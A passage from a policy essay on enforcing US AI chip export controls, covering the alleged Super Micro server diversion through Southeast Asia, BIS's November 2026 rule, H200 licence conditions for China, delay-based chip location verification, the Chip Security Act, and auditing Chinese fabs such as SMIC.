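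Fabs are even harder to inspect than chips, because their machines cannot be sent to an inspector the way a sample of chips can. For older fabs, BIS could start with maintenance records. The foreign supplier's engineers often keep their own copies, which an auditor could compare with the fab's. If the records for a machine differed, the auditor could ask to see that machine, and the supplier could withhold the next spare part until the fab agreed.

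## AI servers diverted through Southeast Asia

Unlike China, Malaysia and Singapore do not try to keep American inspectors out, but smugglers have allegedly still sent billions of dollars' worth of AI servers through Southeast Asia to China. Even with the host's consent, an inspector may face a buyer who lies and a government that has no reliable record of which goods have left the country.

### The Super Micro case

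On 19 March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* described this as the biggest chip-smuggling case since the United States began restricting Nvidia's sales to China in 2022.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the co-founder, was also a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls only Company-1, as a false buyer:

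1. Company-1 ordered the servers and claimed it would use them itself. Its executives and the defendants prepared false documents so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repackage the servers and send them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no amount for the rest of the two years and does not say that all the servers reached China.

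Those weeks came just before the United States was due to start requiring licences for AI chips going to Southeast Asia. Business Standard reported that in January 2025 Liaw allegedly urged a Company-1 executive to move faster to beat the 13 May deadline. The Trump administration then dropped the requirement, so exporters could keep shipping to countries such as Malaysia and Thailand without BIS reviewing each sale.

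Super Micro's compliance staff audited a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification that December. Prosecutors say the conspirators prepared substitute equipment for both inspections because the real servers had already gone to China. If they are right, the inspections came about three and seven months after the May shipments.

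The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation but does not say what started it or whether the December inspection raised suspicions. Prosecutors now have surveillance camera images of some of the preparations for that inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's sentencing hearing is on 8 September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The charges against Liaw and Chang are therefore still allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant. It hired outside lawyers, who brought in forensic accountants (Fortune, 2026).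 In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme.

### What an inspection has to establish

Counting the servers in a warehouse doesn't establish that they are real or that they are the ones that were exported. A label with a serial number can be moved to another machine, so the auditor should switch the servers on and read the identity of the chips inside. The auditor should then compare the chips with the manufacturer's production records, because a dishonest buyer can change its own inventory to match whatever is in the warehouse.

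Inspectors can easily expose wholesale substitution by testing even a few machines, but small thefts are much harder to catch. If 90% of the servers in a building were fakes, testing two at random would find at least one fake 99% of the time.

Warehouses rarely have the power or cooling needed to run these tests on AI servers, so the auditor could choose some boxes and have the owner install those servers in a working data centre while the auditor watches. Long storage also needs an explanation, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them would normally want to use them. The company might have an innocent reason, such as a delayed electricity connection, which the auditor can check with the power company.

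If the buyer has several sites, the auditor has to count the servers at all of them at the same time or mark each server, so that nobody can present the same machines twice. The count is also valid only for that day. Repeat visits at unpredictable times would help, as would cameras that send their footage straight to the auditor.

The Super Micro indictment also suggests that relying on inspectors employed by the seller is risky. The company's compliance team was trying to find diversion while, prosecutors say, one of its most senior sales executives was helping to hide it. An auditor should not tell anyone who earns money from the sale when it will inspect or which servers it will check.

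### Inspectors and records in the region

BIS's single officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia could do only a small part of the inspections that Aarne and Grunewald propose. If BIS's 11 officers worldwide shared its yearly checks equally, each would do about 136. At that rate, the proposed inspections of a million chips would occupy about six officers.

A cooperative host government can supply some of the missing staff. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it may have diverted some to China. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the American account. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped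 selling to the company. By mid-November 2026, the United States had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, it has hired an American law firm to count its chips but has not disclosed how many it owns. The count may be honest, but the company under suspicion chose the auditor, a weakness it shares with Gujarat's old system.

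In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained that the country had opened its own investigation in February 2025 and learned of BIS's interest only around June. The two friendly governments had been investigating the same company separately for about four months. Singapore then asked Super Micro about the servers' movements and received very little help. To trace goods, a host country needs the seller's records as much as the exporting state needs access to the site.

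Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, quoted in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, said that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only about 1% of its chips were in use there in 2025. An auditor in Singapore would often find a contract but no servers. Wong says his government knows exactly how data centres use the chips that do arrive, and he has offered to help American officials check.

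Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors need an offence under its own law, such as a false declaration. They have charged five people and six companies in a case involving servers that may contain restricted Nvidia chips. The latest defendant faces 41 charges over the purchase of 917 servers. Investigators also want to know whether servers declared as going to Malaysia ended up elsewhere, but they cannot establish this from Singapore alone.

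Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or move them through the country, but not to import them. The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports that the trade ministry has visited data centres used by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate. The ministry stressed that these visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone, and it was still working with customs to find out whether any chips had left the country. The ministry is right to check with customs before clearing anyone, because without arrival and departure records an inspector cannot know how many servers a room should contain.

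At least one rack evidently reached China despite the permit requirement. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte said that 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre had come from a system it delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte traced the system by its serial numbers, had obtained the necessary export permits and had made the buyer promise not to resell it to restricted destinations. Gigabyte could use the serial numbers to identify the buyer only after the system had turned up in China, and they do not show who moved it.

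In a separate prosecution, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China by another route, through Thailand. More inspectors in Malaysia and Singapore could push some smuggling towards countries with fewer of them.

### Trackers in shipments

US officials have also tracked some shipments without site visits. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that they had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers they thought likely to be diverted to China. The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

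Officials can fit a tracker to goods before they leave the United States, which can reveal a diversion as it happens. In the Super Micro case, a working tracker could have shown servers leaving Southeast Asia months before the first warehouse inspection. Officials could also have used it to decide which warehouse to visit and when.

A tracker shows only its own location, so someone who finds it can remove it and send the server on without it. Reuters reported that resellers in China already search shipments for trackers. A lost signal proves very little by itself, because the battery may be flat or a building may be blocking the signal, but officials should treat it as a reason to inspect. A hidden device that keeps transmitting from another country also raises the question of that country's consent, though much less visibly than an American officer visiting in person.

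### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS has since moved much of the checking to before the sale. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, is to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule has three main parts for AI chips and servers, apart from separate provisions on chip factories:

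| Destination | When the exporter needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | For all covered chips and servers | Recipients with their headquarters in the United States, if the exporter reports the sales monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | For all covered chips and servers | Transactions that involve only companies BIS has approved in advance |
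| A data centre anywhere in the world | If the exporter knows that it will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries | Computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it |

Total processing performance is a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) introduced in an earlier chip rule. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

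990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 H100 chips. At eight chips to a server, that is 95 servers. The newer B200, one of the chips in the Super Micro case, scores about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

Data centres that work together as one pool count as a single data centre. This matters most for training large AI models, which requires many chips to exchange data constantly. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres, but combining them for one large training run would be much harder.

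The control also covers chips that exporters delivered before the rule existed. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop their existing activities. Now a data centre that already provides more than the threshold has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review adds that an operator that later starts serving Chinese companies on that scale needs BIS's permission, even though the chips have not moved. An auditor who visited only at delivery would miss that change in customers.

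BIS published the rule three days after announcing it, and the rule took effect immediately. Buyers therefore had little time to repeat the rush of spring 2025, when they had known the planned start date for four months.

BIS will decide applications for the five named countries case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the agency will consider each country's export controls and cooperation with BIS. Host governments therefore have a reason to admit and help inspectors, since this may get local companies their chips. According to HeadTopics, Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose. By 30 November it had told operators that use advanced chips to follow the American rule, although it says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

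### A presumption in place of an inspection

The worldwide control applies only if the exporter knows what the data centre will do, which gives exporters a reason not to ask. BIS therefore requires them to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers.

Holland & Knight explain that if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter then needs a licence, unless it resolves the warning sign before shipping.

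BIS can apply this rule without entering a building or getting the host's consent, because it can penalise the exporter. The presumption is milder than the one in the American forced labour Act, because a data centre only has to provide enough information about its customers.

This could matter a great deal in Malaysia. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to reveal their end users, and that people in the industry estimate that about half the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia already asks its cloud partners there for some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49%. The new rule gives every supplier a strong incentive to answer.

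However, the presumption only penalises companies that stay silent, so it doesn't catch one that lies convincingly. Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro false documents naming itself as the end user. A company that did this could look fully cooperative under the new rule. Exporters also have a reason to accept weak evidence, because they might lose the sale if they investigate thoroughly.

The destination licences could have helped more in that case, because BIS would have seen orders worth $2.5 billion from one company and could have asked where it had the buildings and electricity to run the servers. The presumption also discourages buyers from hiding information. But a licensing officer still works from documents, which can be false. To deter buyers from giving false answers, BIS needs inspectors to make random visits to some of those whose answers look satisfactory.

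### Objections from the region

Many companies object to the delay. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, predicts in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that new projects with Chinese links will wait months, because lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, though Singapore's government says such reports remain unconfirmed.

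*The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, points out that buyers now have to disclose who will eventually use the chips, even though they may not know. The objection has some merit for a small reseller several steps from the final customer, but a smuggler would also choose a supply chain in which nobody knows who that customer is.

Singapore's non-American operators have a stronger complaint. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier system in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can receive chips without the new destination licences while local rivals cannot. BIS can defend this on practical grounds, because it can demand records from American companies and punish them at home. The worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers also still applies to them. Even so, the charges against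 Super Micro's co-founder suggest that a company based in America is not necessarily honest. BIS could treat local companies more fairly by offering the same exemption to those that admit auditors and pass repeated inspections.

Singapore's government says it wants "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and has been discussing the details with Washington. Its concern is partly political. Okun and Viterale argue in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies that have long served both American and Chinese partners may now have to choose. The rule permits Chinese customers below the threshold and lets operators apply for licences above it, so an analyst they quote overstates it in summing up Washington's message as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". But an operator might drop Chinese customers anyway to avoid the paperwork.

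China may also punish companies that comply. Okun and Viterale point out that China's Commerce Ministry warned companies in May 2025 that applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate Chinese law. A Malaysian data centre could then lose its chip supply if it withheld customer information, or risk its business in China if it handed it over.

Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

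Export auditors could ease one of these conflicts. A data centre may be reluctant to show its customer list to a chip supplier, especially one that also sells to the data centre's competitors. It could instead show the list and its usage records to an accredited auditor, who would tell the supplier only whether any restricted customer exceeded the limit. This would work only if BIS accepted the auditor's report as sufficient information. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

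## Nvidia H200 sales to China and chip location checks

The November 2026 rule limits the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, but they can still legally import one advanced American AI chip, Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for these sales, on conditions that somebody would have to check inside Chinese data centres. Official visits there need approval from China's Ministry of Commerce, so a way to check the chips from abroad would be valuable.

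### What BIS can check before an H200 leaves

BIS used to presume that it would deny these licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that since 15 January BIS has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, the same as the H100's, but its memory is larger and faster. The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

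Before each shipment, a laboratory in the United States has to confirm that the chips perform as the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no Chinese owners or financial ties to the exporter or the buyer. This makes it more independent than an export auditor whom the importer chooses and pays. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they have to enter the United States for the test, and whoever imports them there pays a 25% tariff.

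The test would also be a good time to record each chip's serial number and cryptographic identity, so that an inspector in China would have a list that the buyer did not write.

Most of the other conditions concern what the buyer does later. The table lists the conditions that Morgan Lewis and Mondaq (2026) describe and who could check each one.

| Condition | Before shipment | Once the chip is in China |
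|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as stated | The US laboratory tests it | An inspector with access could match the chip to the test record |
| China and Macau receive no more than half the amount shipped to US customers for use at home | BIS can examine the exporter's sales records | Nobody needs to visit China |
| The buyer screens its own customers | BIS can read the written procedures | The buyer, or an auditor with access to its customer files, could check whether staff follow them |
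| The applicant names remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places | BIS can screen the names | The data centre could check its login and billing records, though a front company may hide the real user |
| Nobody uses the chip for military, intelligence or weapons work | BIS can check the buyer against its lists | The operator may know, but outsiders would need its logs or an insider |
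| A company selling AI services does not secretly transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | BIS can obtain a promise | Only the company could realistically check, because staff can copy the files |
| The buyer protects the site physically | BIS can read a description | An inspector could check on site, or partly by video |

The main obstacle is probably getting permission to enter the buildings, which BIS cannot buy. BIS could afford the audits themselves. At Aarne and Grunewald's estimated price, auditing 600,000 chips would cost about $1.5 million a year. Mondaq expected BIS to receive at least $10 million in its 2026 budget to enforce restrictions worldwide on who may use advanced chips and for what purpose.

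The buyers also proposed changes to the conditions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter proposed national security conditions for H200 sales. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, combined their edits and presented their position to American officials. Sellers and buyers often know best whether a condition is practical, but these buyers also had an interest in weak checks. The committee's summary does not list the edits, so it is unclear whether they weakened the conditions.

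According to the committee, the Chinese companies also wanted Nvidia to sell through two firms that press reports had linked to smuggling. When asked about this, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters a great deal under the January rule, which allows sales to approved civilian buyers and forbids military use. If an approved buyer could freely pass its chips to anyone else in the country, BIS would have little reason to vet buyers.

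### How many H200s have reached China

On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

By November there were apparently many more. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large mainland internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small quantities had arrived through intermediaries.

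Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October. It did not say how much of that total came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed Hopper products to China but gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

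These figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips in those three months, it would have received only $4,000 for each. At a more realistic $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Nvidia is also unlikely to have sold the rest much earlier, because Kessler said hardly any had arrived by mid-July. The stockpile may be smaller than the two people claimed, or it may include chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sold or that reached China by other routes.

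An auditor could help settle this by counting the chips. BIS has an officer in Hong Kong, and chips stored in warehouses there are easier to find than chips spread across mainland data centres, so BIS should want the count done before the stock moves.

The Chinese government has held back imports because it does not want to rely more on American technology. CNA relays a report that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for running finished models. The companies seem keen to buy. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. An approved buyer could therefore make a large profit by reselling its chips to a company that BIS had not approved.

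Chinese companies are also buying Nvidia products that the H200 arrangement does not cover. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with US export controls. Checking every H200, even perfectly, would therefore leave much of the Nvidia computing power in China unexamined.

### How a delay-based location check works

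A chip can help prove its location by answering a message quickly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank IAPS, where Aarne and Grunewald work, favours this method over satellite positioning because researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes GPS signals. GPS signals also do not pass easily through data centre walls.

The check has four steps:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
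2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance and keep it on a computer near the landmark. If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* must satisfy

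*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (ms), or 0.01 seconds, the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the landmark. If several landmarks send messages, the chip must be within the permitted distance of all of them, which narrows down the area.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a poor connection. Internet traffic also often takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

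A cheat could get around the fibre limit by sending part of the message by radio, which travels at almost 300,000 km a second. The landmark can allow for this by assuming the higher speed, which raises the distance limit for a 10 ms reply to 1,500 km. But it would then need faster replies to prove that a chip is within a given distance, and IAPS suspects that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail such a test, perhaps more than half the time.

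The signature can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone extracted the key, another device could use a copy to answer from beside the landmark while the real chip was elsewhere. James Petrie, a chip security specialist quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says that Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove. A government laboratory would have a better chance of extracting it than a smuggler.

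IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each. The cheaper system may cover fewer places. Either system would cost little compared with the chips. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented cloud servers.

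### Why it works less well inside China

Suppose BIS wants to check an H200 licensed for a data centre in Beijing, and its nearest trusted landmark is in Seoul, about 950 km away. Even over a perfectly straight fibre, the signal's round trip would take at least 9.5 ms.

| Reply to Seoul | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at light speed | What BIS learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | The chip is not in Beijing |
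| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | The chip could be in Beijing, Shanghai or Seoul |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | The chip could be in almost any large Chinese city, but not in Moscow |

The 5 ms reply shows why the method suits countries such as Malaysia and South Korea, where the auditor wants to know that a chip has not gone to China. A fast reply to a local landmark can prove this without Chinese help. An H200 is allowed in China, so the auditor needs to know whether it is in the right building. A server in Seoul might show that the chip had gone to Moscow, but not that it had moved from an internet company in Beijing to a military laboratory across the city.

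Landmark servers inside China would give tighter limits on a chip's location. Recent methods can have a typical error of under 10 km if landmarks are plentiful and well placed, according to IAPS. But BIS would have to trust the servers, and anyone who controlled one could make it report false times. American diplomatic buildings could house some of them, although the messages would still cross Chinese networks, which the authorities can slow or block.

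The owner also has to connect the chips to a network that the landmarks can reach. Companies have legitimate security reasons to keep some systems offline, and a military laboratory would almost certainly do so. Beijing could also forbid companies to install the necessary software or answer foreign landmarks. IAPS sorts possible cheats by their resources and how much they fear getting caught. The hardest to stop are those, such as some states, that will spend heavily and do not mind getting caught. A company that fears losing its licence is easier to stop, but it may move into the hardest group if its government takes over deceiving BIS.

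The location check also doesn't show who is using a chip or what they are using it for. An H200 could respond to every location check from its licensed building while a military customer used it over the internet.

### What a silent chip can prove

A chip may stop responding because it has broken, because its owner has switched it off or disconnected it, or because somebody has sold it. From the lack of a response alone, BIS cannot tell which of these happened or where the chip is. BIS learns a little more from a late reply, because the signature proves that the chip works and that its owner can connect it.

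Missing responses, like refused visits, are more informative when they are selective. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 licensed chips, and about 200 fail to respond on an ordinary day. If China blocked the messages nationwide, all 10,000 would stop responding, as would the chips at every other licensed site. If 1,000 chips stopped responding for weeks while the others in the building continued, a national block could not explain it. BIS would have good reason to ask about those 1,000, and could request that the owner send a few of them, chosen at random, to an American consulate.

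The owner could also make the pattern harder to read by switching off chips at random before moving any. A licence condition could prevent this by limiting how long a chip may stay offline, say to 14 days. After that, BIS would count the chip as unverified and hold back the next shipment. Companies with a legitimate reason to keep chips offline would need an alternative, such as an on-site count.

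BIS and Nvidia would also have to follow up on missing chips, even in small numbers. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips fill only about six servers, and a record-keeping error could explain the gap. But if nobody follows up on gaps of that size, a smuggler can take chips in small batches.

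### Nvidia's own tracking software

The chip industry long argued that location checks might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements in a proposed law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that it could develop a system to send limited information about a chip's location. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the proposed law, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

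On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the requirement applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Large internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance do more than rent out chips, so the requirement may not cover the main buyers of the H200.

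The announcement makes it much harder to claim that tracking is impossible, but it does not show that the software can withstand a customer who is trying to fake a chip's location. Judging that would require an independent laboratory to attack the software, and BIS would need to know whether the location comes from timed, signed replies or from information the customer could alter. BIS should also receive the raw results, including every missing reply, so that it does not depend on Nvidia's judgement of which gaps matter.

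### Beijing's suspicion of backdoors

The Chinese government has its own worries about what American companies put in their chips, and in 2025 a Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden ways to gain access to a device. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors and no "kill switches" for turning them off remotely. Transformer links the Chinese questions to the American proposals for location tracking and points out that a delay-based check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch.

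This is true of the check itself, but Beijing's suspicion has some basis. IAPS suggests that future systems could disable or slow a chip when its location is wrong. A Chinese company that accepted a location update from Nvidia would have to trust that a later update would not add such a feature. Nvidia could reduce the problem by letting outside experts examine the software and letting owners refuse updates unrelated to location. Chinese authorities might still reject the check, because they also have an industrial reason to discourage American chips.

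Some American critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could make chips easier to attack. Any software that answers outside messages adds some risk, but a small program that only signs a random number adds much less than one that collects detailed information or can control the chip. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on the design.

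Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Li Chenyao make a broader case against monitoring in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). They argue that routine American inspections of foreign data centres would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. The host would lose much of its authority over machines on its own soil.

Yao and Li wrote about the draft global rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026, but their argument also applies to the H200 conditions. It is strongest against inspections in which officials enter a building and read its logs. A timed reply reveals far less, and IAPS emphasises that the owner would be choosing to prove a claim about its own chips. However, the owner is not entirely free to refuse if its next delivery depends on the proof.

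### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the original Senate bill, which would have given companies 180 days to add location verification to advanced chips for export and required them to report diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Hiring private export auditors could therefore become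 one way to comply with the law.

Rehman objects that periodic visits need not be random, but the department could require random visits in its regulations. It may have less freedom in choosing technology, because the text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. Companies could use that phrase to resist a better method that appeared later.

The committee's text is also aimed mainly at smuggling. The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip "to destinations of concern". A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China fits this description. An H200 that BIS has licensed for Shanghai is already in a country of concern, so moving it to a military user in Beijing might not count. BIS could cover that case with a licence condition.

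Supporters and opponents also disagree about kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause is unlikely to reassure Beijing much, because a company could still add a kill switch voluntarily and another law could require one.

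The Act is not yet law. In November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final bill with few changes, along with a measure to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for more than half a century.

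If the Act passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide what to accept from buyers in China. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company attestations and timed location signals among the options in the draft. Beijing can block the inspections and the signals, and accepting attestations alone would let Chinese buyers meet the requirement without any independent check. If the department accepts them at all, it should do so only for small first deliveries.

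## SMIC and the problem of auditing a closed fab

BIS would learn nothing from location checks on Nvidia's chips about the AI chips that China makes for itself. Those come mainly from Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, which manufactures chips that other companies design. SMIC depends partly on foreign machines, so export controls apply to what it does with them. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, citing evidence of its activities with "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex" (quoted in Kharon, 2026). The 60-day rule threatens companies with being added to that list, so it gives SMIC, which is already on it, little reason to admit an inspector.

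### Old machines and new chips

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a denser process, although the label no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. American rules class processors made at 16 or 14 nm and below as advanced. When BIS listed SMIC, its policy was to normally refuse licences only for items needed specifically to make chips at 10 nm and below. It reviewed other applications case by case, so SMIC could still get equipment for older chips.

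An auditor would have to find out whether SMIC uses that equipment only for older chips, because many machines can make both older and advanced ones. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* gives the example of ion implanters, which add impurities to silicon to form transistors and are important in both older and advanced processes. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine would be a clear sign of advanced production, but the Netherlands, where the only supplier is based, has never let one go to China. SMIC instead makes 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which also print 28 nm chips.

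A fab can also run an older and an advanced process in the same building, or move wafers through an enclosed bridge to the building next door. A wafer could then pass through a legally supplied machine on one side and a restricted one on the other.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, shows how hard it is to tell from outside what a fab is doing. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several American suppliers to stop certain shipments to two of its plants, according to Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The website of the company's contract chipmaking business lists one of the plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, as a 28 and 22 nm factory. But the sources said that work on a 7 nm process had begun at the site in 2025, with an initial target of a few thousand wafers a month. The other plant, 8a, does not appear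 on the website and was believed to be under construction.

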